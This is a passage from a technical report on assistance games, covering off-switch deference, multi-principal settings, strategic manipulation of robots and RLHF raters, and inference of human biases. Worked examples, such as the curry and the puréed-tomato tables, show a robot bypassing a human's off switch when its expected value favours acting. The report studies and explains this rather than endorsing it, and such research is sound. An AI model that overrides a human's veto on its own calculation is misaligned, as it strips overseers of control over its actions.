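The robot still defers to the human if it knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Otherwise its deference is weakened, even when the human is perfectly rational and the robot is unsure of its plan. Partial remedies are unreliable, because giving the human more information, giving the robot less, or allowing a few more messages can each make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like their counterexamples arise in practice. Their game also lasts only one round, so their results don't cover a robot that can use the time before a decision to explain itself.

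If the human acts optimally, open information is preserved when the robot has no private information or can share all of it. If she chooses only for immediate reward, preserving it also requires a way for her to tell the robot her preferences. If she is noisily rational, the property is weakened, and better communication does not restore it. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, combines the results on interference, shutdown and training from feedback in one framework, and ends by suggesting how they could lead to better methods for building assistants.

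Full communication also probably makes the problem much easier to solve computationally, because a human and a robot who share everything they know face a single decision problem rather than a game between two players with separate information. But a robot that knows far more than a person cannot tell her all of it in the time she has, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

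## Several people with different interests

So far, each human has had the robot to herself. Suppose the woman shares her kitchen with a husband who would rather have stew. The robot's payoff can't be identical to both of theirs, so its designer has to combine them. The usual choice is the sum, which counts a dinner worth 3 to her and 1 to him as 4. (Another is the payoff of whoever does worst.) The robot then maximizes the total, while each of them wants the dinner they like best, so either may gain by misleading it.

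Two 2020 workshop papers with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* introduced the model, one by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues in July and the other by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues in December. Each person the robot serves is called a principal. In both papers, the principals have private preferences and first do a task themselves while the robot watches. The robot then acts alone, aiming to maximize their total utility.

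### Demonstrations as votes

A robot that combines several people's demonstrations into one course of action is in effect holding a vote. Suppose a lodger has joined the couple. Each of them cooks one dinner, and the robot then makes whichever dish most of them cooked, picking at random if there is a tie. The woman values soup at 0.55, stew at 0.40 and salad at 0.05. Her husband cooks stew and the lodger cooks salad. If she cooks soup, there is a three-way tie, and the robot's dinner is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she cooks stew, the robot makes stew, which is worth 0.40 to her, so she does better by hiding her favorite.

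Economists call a voting rule straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that when people may have any preferences, every straightforward rule is a random mixture of two kinds:

- rules that can only ever produce one of two outcomes;
- rules under which a single person chooses from a fixed set of lotteries over outcomes.

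Fickinger and colleagues applied this theorem to robots. A task of limited length has finitely many possible demonstrations and robot behaviors, so any method of choosing the robot's behavior from the demonstrations counts as a voting rule. An ordinary method that takes everyone's wishes into account will therefore sometimes reward a person for giving a misleading demonstration.

Economists usually avoid the theorem by restricting what people can want or by letting them pay each other. Fickinger and colleagues rejected both approaches for robots because preferences in real tasks can take many forms and their model has no money. A third hope is that people might find it too difficult to work out how to cheat.

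### Exaggerating to a robot that averages

People can easily cheat maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that pools everyone's demonstrations and finds the reward weights that make the demonstrations most likely. With those weights, the expected features of the robot's behavior equal the average features of the demonstrations.

If the feature is garlic, the robot uses the average number of cloves. The woman likes two cloves and her husband likes four. If both cook honestly, the robot uses three. But if she cooks with none, the average falls to two, which is exactly what she wants. With N people, her best demonstration is

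N × (her ideal) − (the sum of the others' demonstrations),

or as close to it as she can get. Her husband can do the same. If they have only six cloves, he uses all six and she uses none, and neither can then do better by changing. The robot is back to three cloves, but both of them have cooked a dinner they dislike.

In longer tasks, the cheater has to find a whole sequence of actions with the right features. Fickinger and colleagues wrote this as a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the task. The December paper calls the solution a best response. The July paper calls it only approximate, because the actions are chosen to produce the right average features rather than to directly maximize what the cheater gets from the robot.

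The test used a grid of five by six squares, with three features and 40 steps. The strategic player, a program, gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other player gave weight only to the first feature, the strategic player did best by acting honestly. When the other player gave weight only to the third, which was worthless to the strategic player, the solver took very little time to find a misleading path that served the strategic player better than honesty.

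### Making people live with their demonstrations

The garlic trick is less attractive if the woman has to eat the dinner she cooked. Fickinger and colleagues built their remedy on this. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work while the robot is learning. Each person then maximizes

w × (what her own demonstration is worth to her) + (what the robot's action is worth to her),

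where w is how much the demonstration matters to her relative to the robot's action. (The December paper writes β for w, while the July paper uses β for the inverse of the noise level.) If all rewards are whole numbers, there is a simple threshold for honesty:

1. Any demonstration other than her best one loses her at least 1, which counts as at least w.
2. The most she can gain by changing what the robot does is M, the largest reward it could bring her.
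3. If w is greater than M, misleading the robot never pays, whatever the others do and however the robot combines the demonstrations.

The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step. That is enough if the robot acts once, but in a longer task M has to be at least as large as the total reward the robot could earn for her. If two dishes tie as her favorite, she can still choose between them strategically.

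If rewards are not whole numbers, the threshold is M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one. The woman's best dish is worth 0.55 to her and the next 0.40, so going by her rewards alone, her dinner must count about 3.7 times as much as the robot's. If soup were worth 0.50 to her and stew 0.49, her dinner would have to count 50 times as much.

Repeating people's choices can give them this weight. Fickinger and colleagues let people control the robot for many rounds before it acts once by itself. The robot counts only each person's most frequent choice. With the woman's original preferences, eight rounds are enough to make misleading the robot not worthwhile. To change her most frequent choice, she would have to choose a dish other than her favorite at least four times. She would lose at least 0.60 by doing so, and the robot's single dinner can't be worth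 more than 0.55 to her.

Real consequences prevent some lies even below the threshold. The December paper considers three voters and three options, with each voter's values adding up to 1. Cooking her second choice can help the woman only when the other two split between her second and third choices, as in the example. In that case, if her demonstration has no consequences, she gains whenever her second choice is worth more than the 1/3 she would get from a tie, which is true for one third of all possible preferences. If her own dinner counts as much as the robot's, the gain must also exceed what she loses by eating her second choice instead of her first, and the share falls to one ninth. With the values above, she would gain 0.07 and lose 0.15, so she cooks soup.

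The July paper instead gives 1/9 as the share of preferences that are open to manipulation by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating it. The December figures, a fall from 1/3 to 1/9, would make that share 2/9. Working through the geometry confirms the December figures and gives 1/(3(1 + 2w)) as the share open to manipulation by demonstrating, for any weight w. This is about 1.6% at w = 10 and never reaches zero.

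The remedy works best where the robot does little, but people buy robots to do less of the work themselves, which lowers w. If each person cooks one dinner and the robot then cooks a hundred, w is 0.01 and the manipulable share is 32.7%, hardly less than with no consequences. In the gridworld, the strategic player became honest only when w exceeded about 100.

Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to mix racist remarks into its tweets. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender. That is plausible, but a threat to someone's job discourages offensive messages whether or not they are sincere, whereas the theorem requires that each person lose by departing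 from what she herself wants.

### When honest favorites are not enough

Suppose the couple are honest and never make mistakes. The robot may still fail them.

| | Soup | Salad | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to her | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worth to him | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Salad is the best compromise, but she always picks soup and he always picks stew. They would make the same choices if salad were worthless to both, so the robot can't tell whether to make it.

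Fickinger and colleagues proved the general result for a game in which the robot lets people choose for a while and then commits to one option. With a single person whose noise level approaches zero, the robot has no regret, because it can copy her choice. Unlike in the assistive bandit, she already knows her tastes. With several people, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some preferences. In the table, a robot that settles on soup or stew loses 0.2 per dinner, or 20 over a hundred dinners.

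Human error can help here, because a robot that knows the woman's noise level could learn from her lapses how much she likes her second choice. Under the Boltzmann formula with a noise level of 0.2, she chooses salad 26% of the time with the values in the table, but less than 1% of the time if only soup is worth anything to her. The choices of a perfectly rational person would not give the robot this evidence.

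Fickinger and colleagues also designed a mechanism that gets people to reveal more than their favorite:

1. In each round, everyone chooses a dish. The robot carries out a person's choice only if she has not chosen that dish before. Since she would rather have good dinners sooner, she works down her list from best to worst.
2. A dish earns one point each time someone chooses it first, half a point each time someone chooses it second, a third of a point for third, and so on.
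3. About half the time, the robot ends up picking a dish completely at random. Otherwise it draws one with probability proportional to its points.

They measured the result by its distortion, which is the best possible total divided by the mechanism's expected total, in the worst case. With M dishes, the distortion is at most a constant times √(M log M). A random choice can be M times worse than the best, so the improvement is large for long menus. For the couple, the mechanism's average total is 0.66, compared with 0.80 for salad and 0.60 for either favorite.

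This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem. Drawing a dish with probability proportional to its points is the same as picking one person at random and then drawing from her list, which the theorem allows.

### Raters with an agenda

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also combines the preferences of many raters, and a rater who cares about the finished model has an incentive to misreport her comparisons. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a training method can remove that incentive. A method is strategyproof if no rater ever gains by misreporting.

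They first showed that two existing methods fail this test. One maximizes the raters' total score, and the other protects the worst-off rater. Their example for the first method has two raters. Say one cares only about how funny an answer is and the other only about how accurate it is. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 for humor and 0 for accuracy. The honest totals are 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the model learns to give A. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes humor, the reported total for A drops to 0.5, below B's 0.75. The model then learns to give B, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

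In an extreme case, one rater can destroy almost all the value for everyone else by misreporting her preferences. She claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, including her, because the answer with that feature also contains a little of what she actually wants. In this example, the other raters' preferences must be weak enough that her exaggeration outweighs all of them combined.

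Kleine Buening and colleagues then used Gibbard's theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with at most 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of raters. Suppose ten people each have a favorite dish that is worth 1 to them and that nobody else likes, and they all like lasagna almost as much as their favorite. Lasagna is worth nearly 10 in total, but if one person decides, the group gets that person's favorite, which is worth about 1 in total.

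The paper's own method assumes that a model's features can vary independently of one another. It estimates each rater's weights, takes the median for each feature, and plans cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. A median is harder to manipulate than an average. For example, three people want two, four and five cloves of garlic. If the first pretends to want none, the median is still four. When the method estimates the weights from n comparisons per rater, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the most she can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

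They also state that the method approaches the best total as raters and comparisons accumulate. But their proof assumes that the median and the average converge as the number of raters grows, which is not true when preferences are lopsided. If six people in ten like peanut sauce slightly (+1) and four are allergic to it (−3), the total is −6 and the average is −0.6, but the median is +1. Adding more people in the same proportions leaves the average and the median unchanged.

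*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out enough preferences to allow more strategyproof methods than Gibbard's theorem does. One holds a separate vote on each question the model might face. Another answers each question as a randomly chosen person would, and a single model can imitate this random selection.

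Ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to the lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that if the training questions match the ones the model later faces, the effect on each person's welfare is the same as if the model copied a randomly chosen rater's answer to each question. The method becomes strategyproof as the raters' answers become free of noise, because each answer then shows only which option a rater prefers, and she can't exaggerate how strongly she prefers it. A noisy rater can still gain by pretending to be surer than she is.

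Choosing a decision-maker at random is strategyproof, but Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, typically when a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees. Losses were limited in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and trolley problems. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who rated language model answers would have been better off with a model that chose at random. A designer can set a minimum for each person's welfare, but this lowers the average.

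Another option is to pay people for giving truthful opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that do this even when nobody can check the opinions. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### When one person holds the off switch

The off-switch theorem relies on the human's veto serving the same payoff that the robot maximizes. With two people, this assumption can fail even if neither makes mistakes. The following example was made up for this report.

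The robot is about to cook a strong-smelling curry. The woman is equally likely to enjoy it (+1) or dislike it (−1), and she knows which. Her husband badly wants it (+3). She holds the off switch and uses it in her own interest.

| | She would enjoy it | She would dislike it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to her | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Worth to him | +3 | +3 | 3 |
| Total if the robot acts at once | 4 | 2 | 3 |
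| Total if the robot waits for her | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The robot expects 3 from bypassing her and 2 from waiting, so it bypasses her. She is perfectly rational and knows everything relevant, and the robot is unsure what the action is worth. In the original game, a robot could always wait for such a person. The proof fails here at its second step, which assumes that she lets the robot proceed exactly when U is not negative. U is now the total, but she considers only her own part. When she refuses a curry worth 2 in total, she blocks an action with positive U, just as if she had pressed the switch by mistake.

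If the curry is worth x to the husband, acting at once is worth x on average and waiting is worth (1 + x)/2. Waiting is at least as good as both alternatives only when x is between −1 and 1. So in this example the robot defers to the person with the switch only if the other person has no more at stake than she does.

Payments could fix this too. If the husband paid her 1.2 for accepting the curry, she would approve it either way, and the robot would lose nothing by waiting. He would also be better off, with 1.8 instead of the 1.5 he can expect if she decides without payment.

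The husband can also lower the total payoff by exaggerating how much he values the curry. Suppose it is really worth only 0.5 to him. The robot should then wait, which gives an average total of 0.75. If he convinces the robot that the curry is worth more than 1 to him, it bypasses his wife. His average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5, hers falls from 0.5 to 0, and the total falls to 0.5. A person who can mislead the robot about his preferences can therefore make it bypass someone else's off switch.

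Published work has apparently not analyzed shutdown with several principals. Neither of the 2020 papers on several principals includes an off switch. The off-switch games with more players add robots instead of people. Dable-Heath and colleagues model two robots and one human. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) do the same in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, and they list shutdown with several principals as future work, which they expect to be harder.

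In one result, two robots each control an advertising campaign and can ask the same manager for approval. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager's noise level is 1. A robot on its own would wait for approval, because with these settings it does so whenever the expected value is within 0.5 of zero. But running both campaigns splits the budget between them, and a robot that waits gives the manager the option of running only the other campaign. The only stable outcome in which neither robot randomizes is that both launch without asking. These robots disagree only about the facts, and they would have further reasons to act first if they served people who wanted different things.

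This question already matters in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of systems built on language models, points out that an AI agent may answer to its developer, the organization that deploys it, an operator and a user, whose interests may conflict. It treats resolving these conflicts as an open research problem, and partly as a matter of governance, because someone has to decide whose interests come first.

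### The verdicts on shared payoff and deference

When two principals want different things, the robot's payoff is no longer identical to either person's, which weakens the assumption of a shared payoff. Fickinger et al. and Kleine Buening et al. both found cases in which a person gains by misleading the robot. Designers can restore honesty under certain conditions, such as when demonstrations matter enough to the people who give them, or when the voting rule suits a restricted set of preferences. But the robot may still work against an honest person, because it serves the total payoff of everyone involved.

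Deference is also weakened, though this conclusion is based on the curry example, not a published study. In the example, deference weakens even without human error, missing information or a mistake in the robot's model. The original theorem would still apply if whoever held the switch knew what the plan was worth to each person the robot serves and used the switch for the benefit of them all.

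## Estimating people's biases instead of assuming them

So far, designers have nearly always assumed in advance how people make mistakes, usually with the Boltzmann formula, which treats errors as random. But many human errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work, as people often do. A program designed to attribute such mistakes to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

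One remedy is for the robot to learn a person's biases along with her preferences, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that it cannot learn both from her behavior alone.

### Opposite goals, identical actions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a person's goal into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Suppose a woman makes salad every evening, though she could make soup.

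| What she wants | Her planner | What she makes |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Pick the dish she likes best | Salad |
| Soup | Pick the dish she likes least | Salad |
| No preference | Make salad whatever she likes | Salad |

A helpful robot should make salad in the first case and soup in the second, and in the third it doesn't matter which it makes. Watching her for longer does not help, because even if the menu changes to stew and curry, a woman who picks her favorite still chooses the same dish as a woman with the reverse tastes who picks her least favorite.

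In general, for any behavior and any goal, some planner produces that behavior from that goal, because a planner may ignore the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, it may lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy would. With two dishes, the robot's safest choice is to toss a coin, which on average loses half of what is at stake whichever dish she wants.

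Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. This doesn't solve the problem, for two reasons:

- Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the program stays about as short.
- Any full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior. The statement "she wants to do exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to that. A sensible explanation also has to specify the strength of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

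Choosing the simplest explanation therefore means choosing a useless one. The second point rests partly on informal argument, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation and program length depends on the programming language.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the robot needs "normative assumptions" about which goals and which kinds of reasoning are plausible. It can't learn these from observation. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what someone wanted and where she went wrong. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption, because under it people choose better actions more often than worse ones.

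The same ambiguity appears in data from paid raters. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates the quality of items together with the reliability of each rater. Reliability runs from 1 for a careful rater, through 0 for one who answers at random, to −1 for one who prefers the worse item. The probability of an answer depends only on the rater's reliability multiplied by the difference in quality, so reversing the signs of both leaves it unchanged. Ten honest raters would therefore produce the same data as ten saboteurs if the true quality ranking were reversed. Choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption, such as that most raters are honest.

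### Learning from cases with a known goal

Shah and colleagues tried two extra assumptions, each alongside the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces actions. They learned a person's planning rule by adjusting the network until it reproduced her actions, and inferred what she wanted by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward instead.

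The first version assumes that the robot knows the person's goal in some tasks. The robot learned her planning rule from 7,000 of those tasks, then inferred her goal in 1,000 others. In the second version, the robot knows none of her goals but assumes that she plans fairly well. It began with a network that imitates a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and its estimates of her rewards together.

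The simulated people were programs moving around a grid with seven squares that gave or deducted points. One planned perfectly, and five had a bias: two were tempted by nearby rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that it wouldn't slip, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making 12 in total. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward a robot would earn if it planned perfectly for the goal the method inferred.

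| How the network learned to plan | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| From a simulated perfect planner, with no adjustment | 67.0% |
| From a simulated Boltzmann planner, with no adjustment | 79.7% |
| From the person, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| From the person, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| From the person, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result, and it is another case where better prediction came with worse inference. Without either assumption, the network predicted a perfect planner's moves on new grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% when it started from a perfect planner, but it learned almost nothing about the goal.

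Learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned poorly. When the person planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1%, while the learned versions earned between 86% and 89%. An exact calculation that ignored bias did better than the first learned version for all five biased people without noise, but it earned only 9% for some of the noisy people. Shah and colleagues concluded that, until learned planners improved, robots would need something between complete flexibility and a fixed list of biases.

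Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed most of this loss by training a program to infer rewards directly from behavior, without learning a planner. The program was trained on many examples of behavior paired with known rewards, and it earned nearly all the available reward on Shah and colleagues' grids. They also proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, it approaches the best inference that the behavior allows.

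In tests with a simulated robot arm, training examples with known goals let the program tell a goal from its opposite. It could learn from an arm that always reached for the mirror image of its target, because the examples revealed the pattern. It also inferred a reward from watching an arm only gesture toward the place where an object should go. Another arm trained on that reward moved the object 82% of the way there, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true reward.

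The method fails if people behave differently when it is used than they did in training. When Schwarzer and colleagues had too few examples of rewarded situations, the inferred reward was sometimes high in the wrong situations, and the arm learned to exploit these errors.

Both papers relied on programs whose goals were known exactly. Researchers can assign people a goal and watch them pursue it, but people may plan differently for an assigned goal than for their own. Researchers could instead ask people what they want, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that biases may distort the answers too, and that researchers who misjudge those biases would have no way to notice.

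### When a bias helps the robot

Chan and colleagues asked how much the robot could learn if it knew the person's bias exactly. They modeled each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, the planning equation. A smaller discount factor makes the person short-sighted, and exaggerating the probability of good outcomes makes her optimistic.

In simulations on small random problems, the robot could infer the goal more easily from biased behavior than from perfectly rational behavior. This held for at least some strength of every type of bias except one, a distorted sense of gains and losses modeled on prospect theory.

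A rational person may do the same thing whatever her tastes. Suppose a woman has bread on the counter and a dinner worth 4 to her in the oven, and eating the bread would spoil the dinner. The bread is worth either 0 or 1 to her. If she is rational, she waits for dinner in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about how much she values the bread. If she considers only the next few minutes, she eats the bread when it is worth 1 and leaves it when it is worth 0.

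Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four equally likely goals that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching her. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she valued speed enough. Watching this driver reduced the robot's uncertainty by about as much as ruling out two of the four goals.

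The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Suppose the robot knows that the woman likes bread but not how much. It gives a 10% chance that bread is worth 5 to her, which is more than dinner, and a 90% chance that it is worth 1. It wrongly models her as noisily rational with τ = 1. When she eats the bread, the robot raises the 10% to 63%, and after a second evening to 96%. It then stops cooking dinner. A robot that knew she was short-sighted would have stayed at 10%, because she would eat the bread whether it was worth 5 or 1 to her.

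In the simulations too, treating a biased person as noisily rational was sometimes worse than ignoring her behavior and keeping the initial belief. The robot often did much better if it knew the type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better when it confused one kind of short-sightedness with another. Each simulated person had a single bias, whereas real people have a mixture.

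### Fitting the noise level to the person

A more modest approach keeps the Boltzmann formula and estimates only the noise level. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave each simulated person four practice goals and collected five responses for each goal. They chose the noise level that best explained these responses, then used it to infer an unknown goal from five more responses. They did this separately for demonstrations, choices between two routes, and emergency stops, where the person picks the point at which the robot should halt.

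When people were very noisy, the fitted robot did much better than one that assumed τ = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true level. Assuming too little noise did much more damage than assuming too much. Ghosal and colleagues gave three reasons:

1. If the person never errs, her true goal is among the best explanations of her behavior at any assumed noise level.
2. The less noise the robot assumes, the more certain it becomes from the same evidence.
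3. If she does err, the probability that the robot assigns to her mistake under her true goal shrinks exponentially as 1/τ grows.

For example, suppose the woman prefers salad to soup by one unit, the robot starts with even odds on which she prefers, and she mistakenly orders soup first. A robot that assumes τ = 1 becomes 73% sure that she prefers soup, while one that assumes τ = 0.2 becomes more than 99% sure.

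*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more reassuring. It concludes that a wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward, as with the maximum likelihood robots described earlier, provided the rescaled reward stays within the robot's allowed range. But Ghosal and colleagues' robot learned from only five responses, with a prior and a fixed set of possible rewards, so it couldn't simply rescale its answer.

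Fitting the noise level also reduced regret for people with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or caring mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. The fitted level for a short-sighted person was about the same whatever her goal. For an optimist it varied between goals, so a level fitted on practice goals was a poor match for other goals. Even where fitting helped, a robot that knew the bias often did much better.

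In a user study on the same kind of grid, seven people demonstrated routes with deliberately slippery controls and also chose between pairs of routes. Fitting improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the choices, which people made almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could select the kind of feedback, because it could request choices once fitting showed that the demonstrations were unreliable. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the simulations.

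A single noise level per person may still be too coarse, because someone carrying a hot pot may watch the rim closely and never think about the cat. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore gives each feature of the task its own noise level. The robot directs the person's attention to features that her first demonstrations left unclear, and uses a second set of noise levels for the demonstrations that follow.

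### When most of the answers are wrong

No fixed noise level can correct a mistake that most people make. If three people in four choose the worse answer, the Boltzmann formula implies that it is the better one, and changing τ alters only how much better it seems. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies which errors each standard human model can tolerate, and it reaches a similar condition. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarize the result, a robot that assumes a Boltzmann human is guaranteed to find the best behavior in the long run only if the real human chooses the best action more often than any other.

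Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the noise level vary from one answer to the next. A well-known example of the mistakes they had in mind concerns Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In their method, a language model estimates the probability D that such a bias explains a rater's answer. In terms of τ, their formula is

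τ = 1 + exp(k(D − t)),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply the noise rises around it. An answer that looks unbiased counts almost fully, and one that looks biased counts for little. A rater who avoids the trap in the Linda question keeps her full influence, because the judge assesses her answer and not just the question.

The test used questions designed to trigger 29 types of bias. For each question, three of every four labels favored the biased answer. A language model trained with any fixed noise level gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. A model trained with the varying noise level was right 67.6% of the time.

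The improvement depended on how often the judge recognized the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it recognized more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time. The method also needs outside information to tell biased answers from sound ones. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it had the two backwards. They generated the biased labels themselves, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles the mixture of errors that real raters make.

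Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model decide that people did not mean what they said. Unlike the Linda question, a preference for soup has no provably right answer, so only the woman's own behavior and statements could confirm that a judge was right to discount it.

### How much a small modeling error matters

Every method described so far leaves some error in the human model. As the section on teaching explained, Hong and colleagues proved that a tiny error in the model can in principle ruin the inference, but that strong log-concavity limits the inference's squared error to 2/c times the divergence between the person and the model.

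Hong and colleagues' example of the first result can be retold with a pan that the woman may fill to any level. She fills it to the top, and the robot infers that she likes large portions. In fact she likes small ones, but she greatly overrates a very narrow range of levels at the top, which makes a full pan her single most likely choice. Because the range is so narrow, she still almost never picks a level within it, and her overall behavior is nearly identical to what the model predicts. They consider such a person, and such a demonstration, unlikely in practice.

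With plenty of data, the reassuring result follows in three steps:

1. The robot chooses the reward parameters that make her actions most likely under its model. Log-concavity means that the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from those parameters.
2. At her true parameters, the model's average fit falls short of a perfect description of her behavior by exactly the divergence.
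3. The robot's chosen parameters cannot fit better than a perfect description. So c/2 times the squared error is at most the divergence.

Suppose the woman values soup over salad by 0.12, the robot knows that this difference lies between −1 and 1, and it assumes τ = 1. It expects her to choose soup 53% of the time, but she chooses it 60% of the time because the soup pot is easier to reach. The divergence is only 0.01, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.32. The robot infers a difference of 0.41. The error of 0.29 is within the bound, but the robot's estimate of her preference is more than three times the true value.

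The condition fails in some ordinary tasks. In one small grid, moving up is the best first step when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing the person move up supports two very different goals. Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for specific biases, but these bounds can be too loose to use. With five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound is 500 if the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.97.

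Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the robot a series of human models ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the players, the more accurately the robot inferred where the pad was.

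Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they concluded from a general mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They disagree with Hong and colleagues less about the mathematics than about which cases to expect. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that a designer who trusts their bound where its condition fails could get a disastrous result without knowing it. They also note that even a small error in the reward can have large consequences when the robot acts in a new environment.

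### The verdicts on joint optimality and deference

A wrong model of a person's biases weakens the guarantee of joint optimality. The guarantee holds if the robot knows the person's planning rule exactly or can learn it from cases where the person's goal is known. Fitting a noise level or assuming the right type of bias usually reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. These conclusions rest mostly on experiments in which the robot watches first and acts later, and the people do not adapt to the robot, whereas in a full assistance game they would.

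None of these experiments tested whether a robot would defer to a human. Most measured the accuracy of the inferred reward or how well a robot would perform by pursuing it. Ghosal and colleagues included emergency stops, but their robot always halted and treated the stop as evidence about the goal. Carey's example of a sign error showed that accuracy still matters for deference.

A fitted noise level could affect deference in two opposite ways. For a fixed belief about the woman's goal, a robot that expects fewer mistakes has more reason to wait for her decision. But it also treats her past mistakes as stronger evidence of her goal than they are. Suppose she prefers salad by one unit and her true noise level is 3. She has ordered soup three evenings in a row, which happens about 7% of the time. The robot, which started with even odds between soup and salad, is about to purée the tomatoes.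 It values doing so at +2 if she wants soup and −3 if she wants salad.

| Noise level the robot assumes | Its probability for soup | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| 3 (correct) | 73% | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The robot that overestimates her rationality bypasses her and ruins the salad, while the one that models her noise level correctly waits, and she usually stops it in time.

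A robot that models a person's biases in more detail also has more ways to dismiss her order as a mistake. If it has learned that she tends to stop things too early, it may discount a command to stop. Whether that helps her depends on whether it has learned the right bias.

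## Human models trained by imitation

A robot that helps someone while still learning their goal has to predict what that person will do next. The robots in earlier sections mostly based this prediction on a formula, such as Boltzmann's. A designer can instead record people at work, train a neural network to imitate them, and then use the network in place of a human while the robot trains.

### Fixing the human's policy

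If the human follows a fixed rule, only the robot still has decisions to make. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit this step to Shah, Freire and colleagues, who showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that finding the robot's best response is then a POMDP, a planning problem with a single decision-maker. Rohin Shah described the conversion on the podcast TalkRL:

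1. The reward parameter θ becomes a part of the state that the robot cannot see.
2. The human's behavior becomes part of the transition rule, so what happens next depends on the robot's action, the visible state and θ.

Here the woman's behavior depends only on her goal and the state of the kitchen, whereas in the planning methods of Hadfield-Menell et al. and Malik et al., it depended on the robot's plan.

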